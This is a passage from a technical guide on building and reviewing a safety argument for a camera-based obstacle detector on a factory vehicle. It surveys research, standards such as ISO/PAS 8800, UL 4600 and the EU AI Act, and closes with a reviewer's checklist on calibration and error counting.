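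Burton and Herd mainly recommend simplifying the task and the surroundings. Because it is hard to define everything that counts as a pedestrian, they suggest requiring a detector to find all obstacles, human or not. The factory's form already counts anything in the marked path as an obstacle. They would then lift restrictions gradually as operating evidence accumulates, repeating the assurance work each time. The factory could allow the vehicle onto wet floors this way, once a retrained model had passed its own error counts there.

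They conclude that a convincing argument may be possible if either the surroundings and task or the system is well understood. If neither is, they consider such an argument inconceivable with current methods. They base this judgement on an analysis of arguments, not on an experiment, but it is a good reason to keep conditions in the factory narrow. Nobody can fully explain the camera model, so the argument has to rely on knowledge of the building.

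Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) still see gaps between the assurance of autonomous AI systems and that of conventional safety-critical systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, they propose combining several extensions to current practice, but expect this only to "go some way" towards reducing the gaps.

### Standards and regulations

The analyst has to write the claim whichever standard is used. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles* (2024), is the closest in subject. It covers AI on board road vehicles, so it doesn't apply to a factory flatbed, but the same approach can be used there. It includes AI that serves as a safety mechanism, as the stopping rule does. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, so it sets out principles for an argument specific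 to each project. Its sections cover managing uncertainty, designing metrics and thresholds, and re-evaluating the argument periodically. None of its headings mentions calibration, and the one on "confidence" refers to trust in development tools. A supplier's statement that it followed ISO/PAS 8800 therefore can't replace error counts.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), applies across industries. It covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The factory's laser scanners are in the second group. The report's draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), has sections on environmental change, drift, the choice of metrics, and detectors that trigger a switch to another mode. The testing company Nemko points out that a technical report offers guidance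 and is not mandatory.

Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, engineers will use Part 1 together with existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI adds that the series will consider how security threats can affect safety. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, contains examples, and the comment period for its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. The analyst should check the status of each part before citing it as a requirement.

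UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case and calls for indicators that show during operation whether the case's claims still hold. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning asks applicants to define an operating domain and monitor whether inputs stay inside it. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise planned changes to a medical device's model in advance, together with the tests for them. This is a useful precedent for the expiry clause, because the factory could also agree in advance on the tests that a new model version must pass.

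Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not mention calibration. If the instructions gave the camera model's accuracy as 97%, the factory still would not know how often the model is correct when its confidence score is above 0.95.

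### A reviewer's checklist

Hawkins and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, to a degree that suits the risk. The same should apply to the review, so the reviewer should not have trained the model, chosen the threshold or promised a delivery date.

| Question | Error that it would catch |
|---|---|
| Which number does the software compare with the threshold? | Someone treats a rescaled score as a probability |
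| Does the limit apply to outputs or to encounters? | Only 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, but the vehicle drives on in most encounters |
| How many independent encounters did staff test, and how many errors did they count? | The analyst counts 3,000 frames from 100 encounters as 3,000 trials |
| What is the upper bound in the worst condition? | A low pooled rate hides a high one under emergency lighting |
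| Who had used the test frames before? | The threshold looks good because someone chose it on the same frames |
| How many labels did a second person check? | Wrong labels hide missed obstacles |
| Did staff test the installed version on the vehicle's own computer? | Compression has changed the scores |
| Why should the error rate stay the same after each expected change? | The analyst applies an odds correction to pallets that look different from the old ones |
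| What does the vehicle do if the score is missing, late or invalid? | The planner keeps driving on an old "path clear" |
| How often do operators restart the vehicle without looking? | Needless stops have disabled the human safeguard |
| Where else does the calculation count the stopping rule? | The rule lowers the hazard rate twice |
| What could an attacker change? | The analyst applies an error rate from ordinary frames to altered ones |
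| Who withdraws the claim, and after which findings? | The vehicle keeps running on an expired claim |
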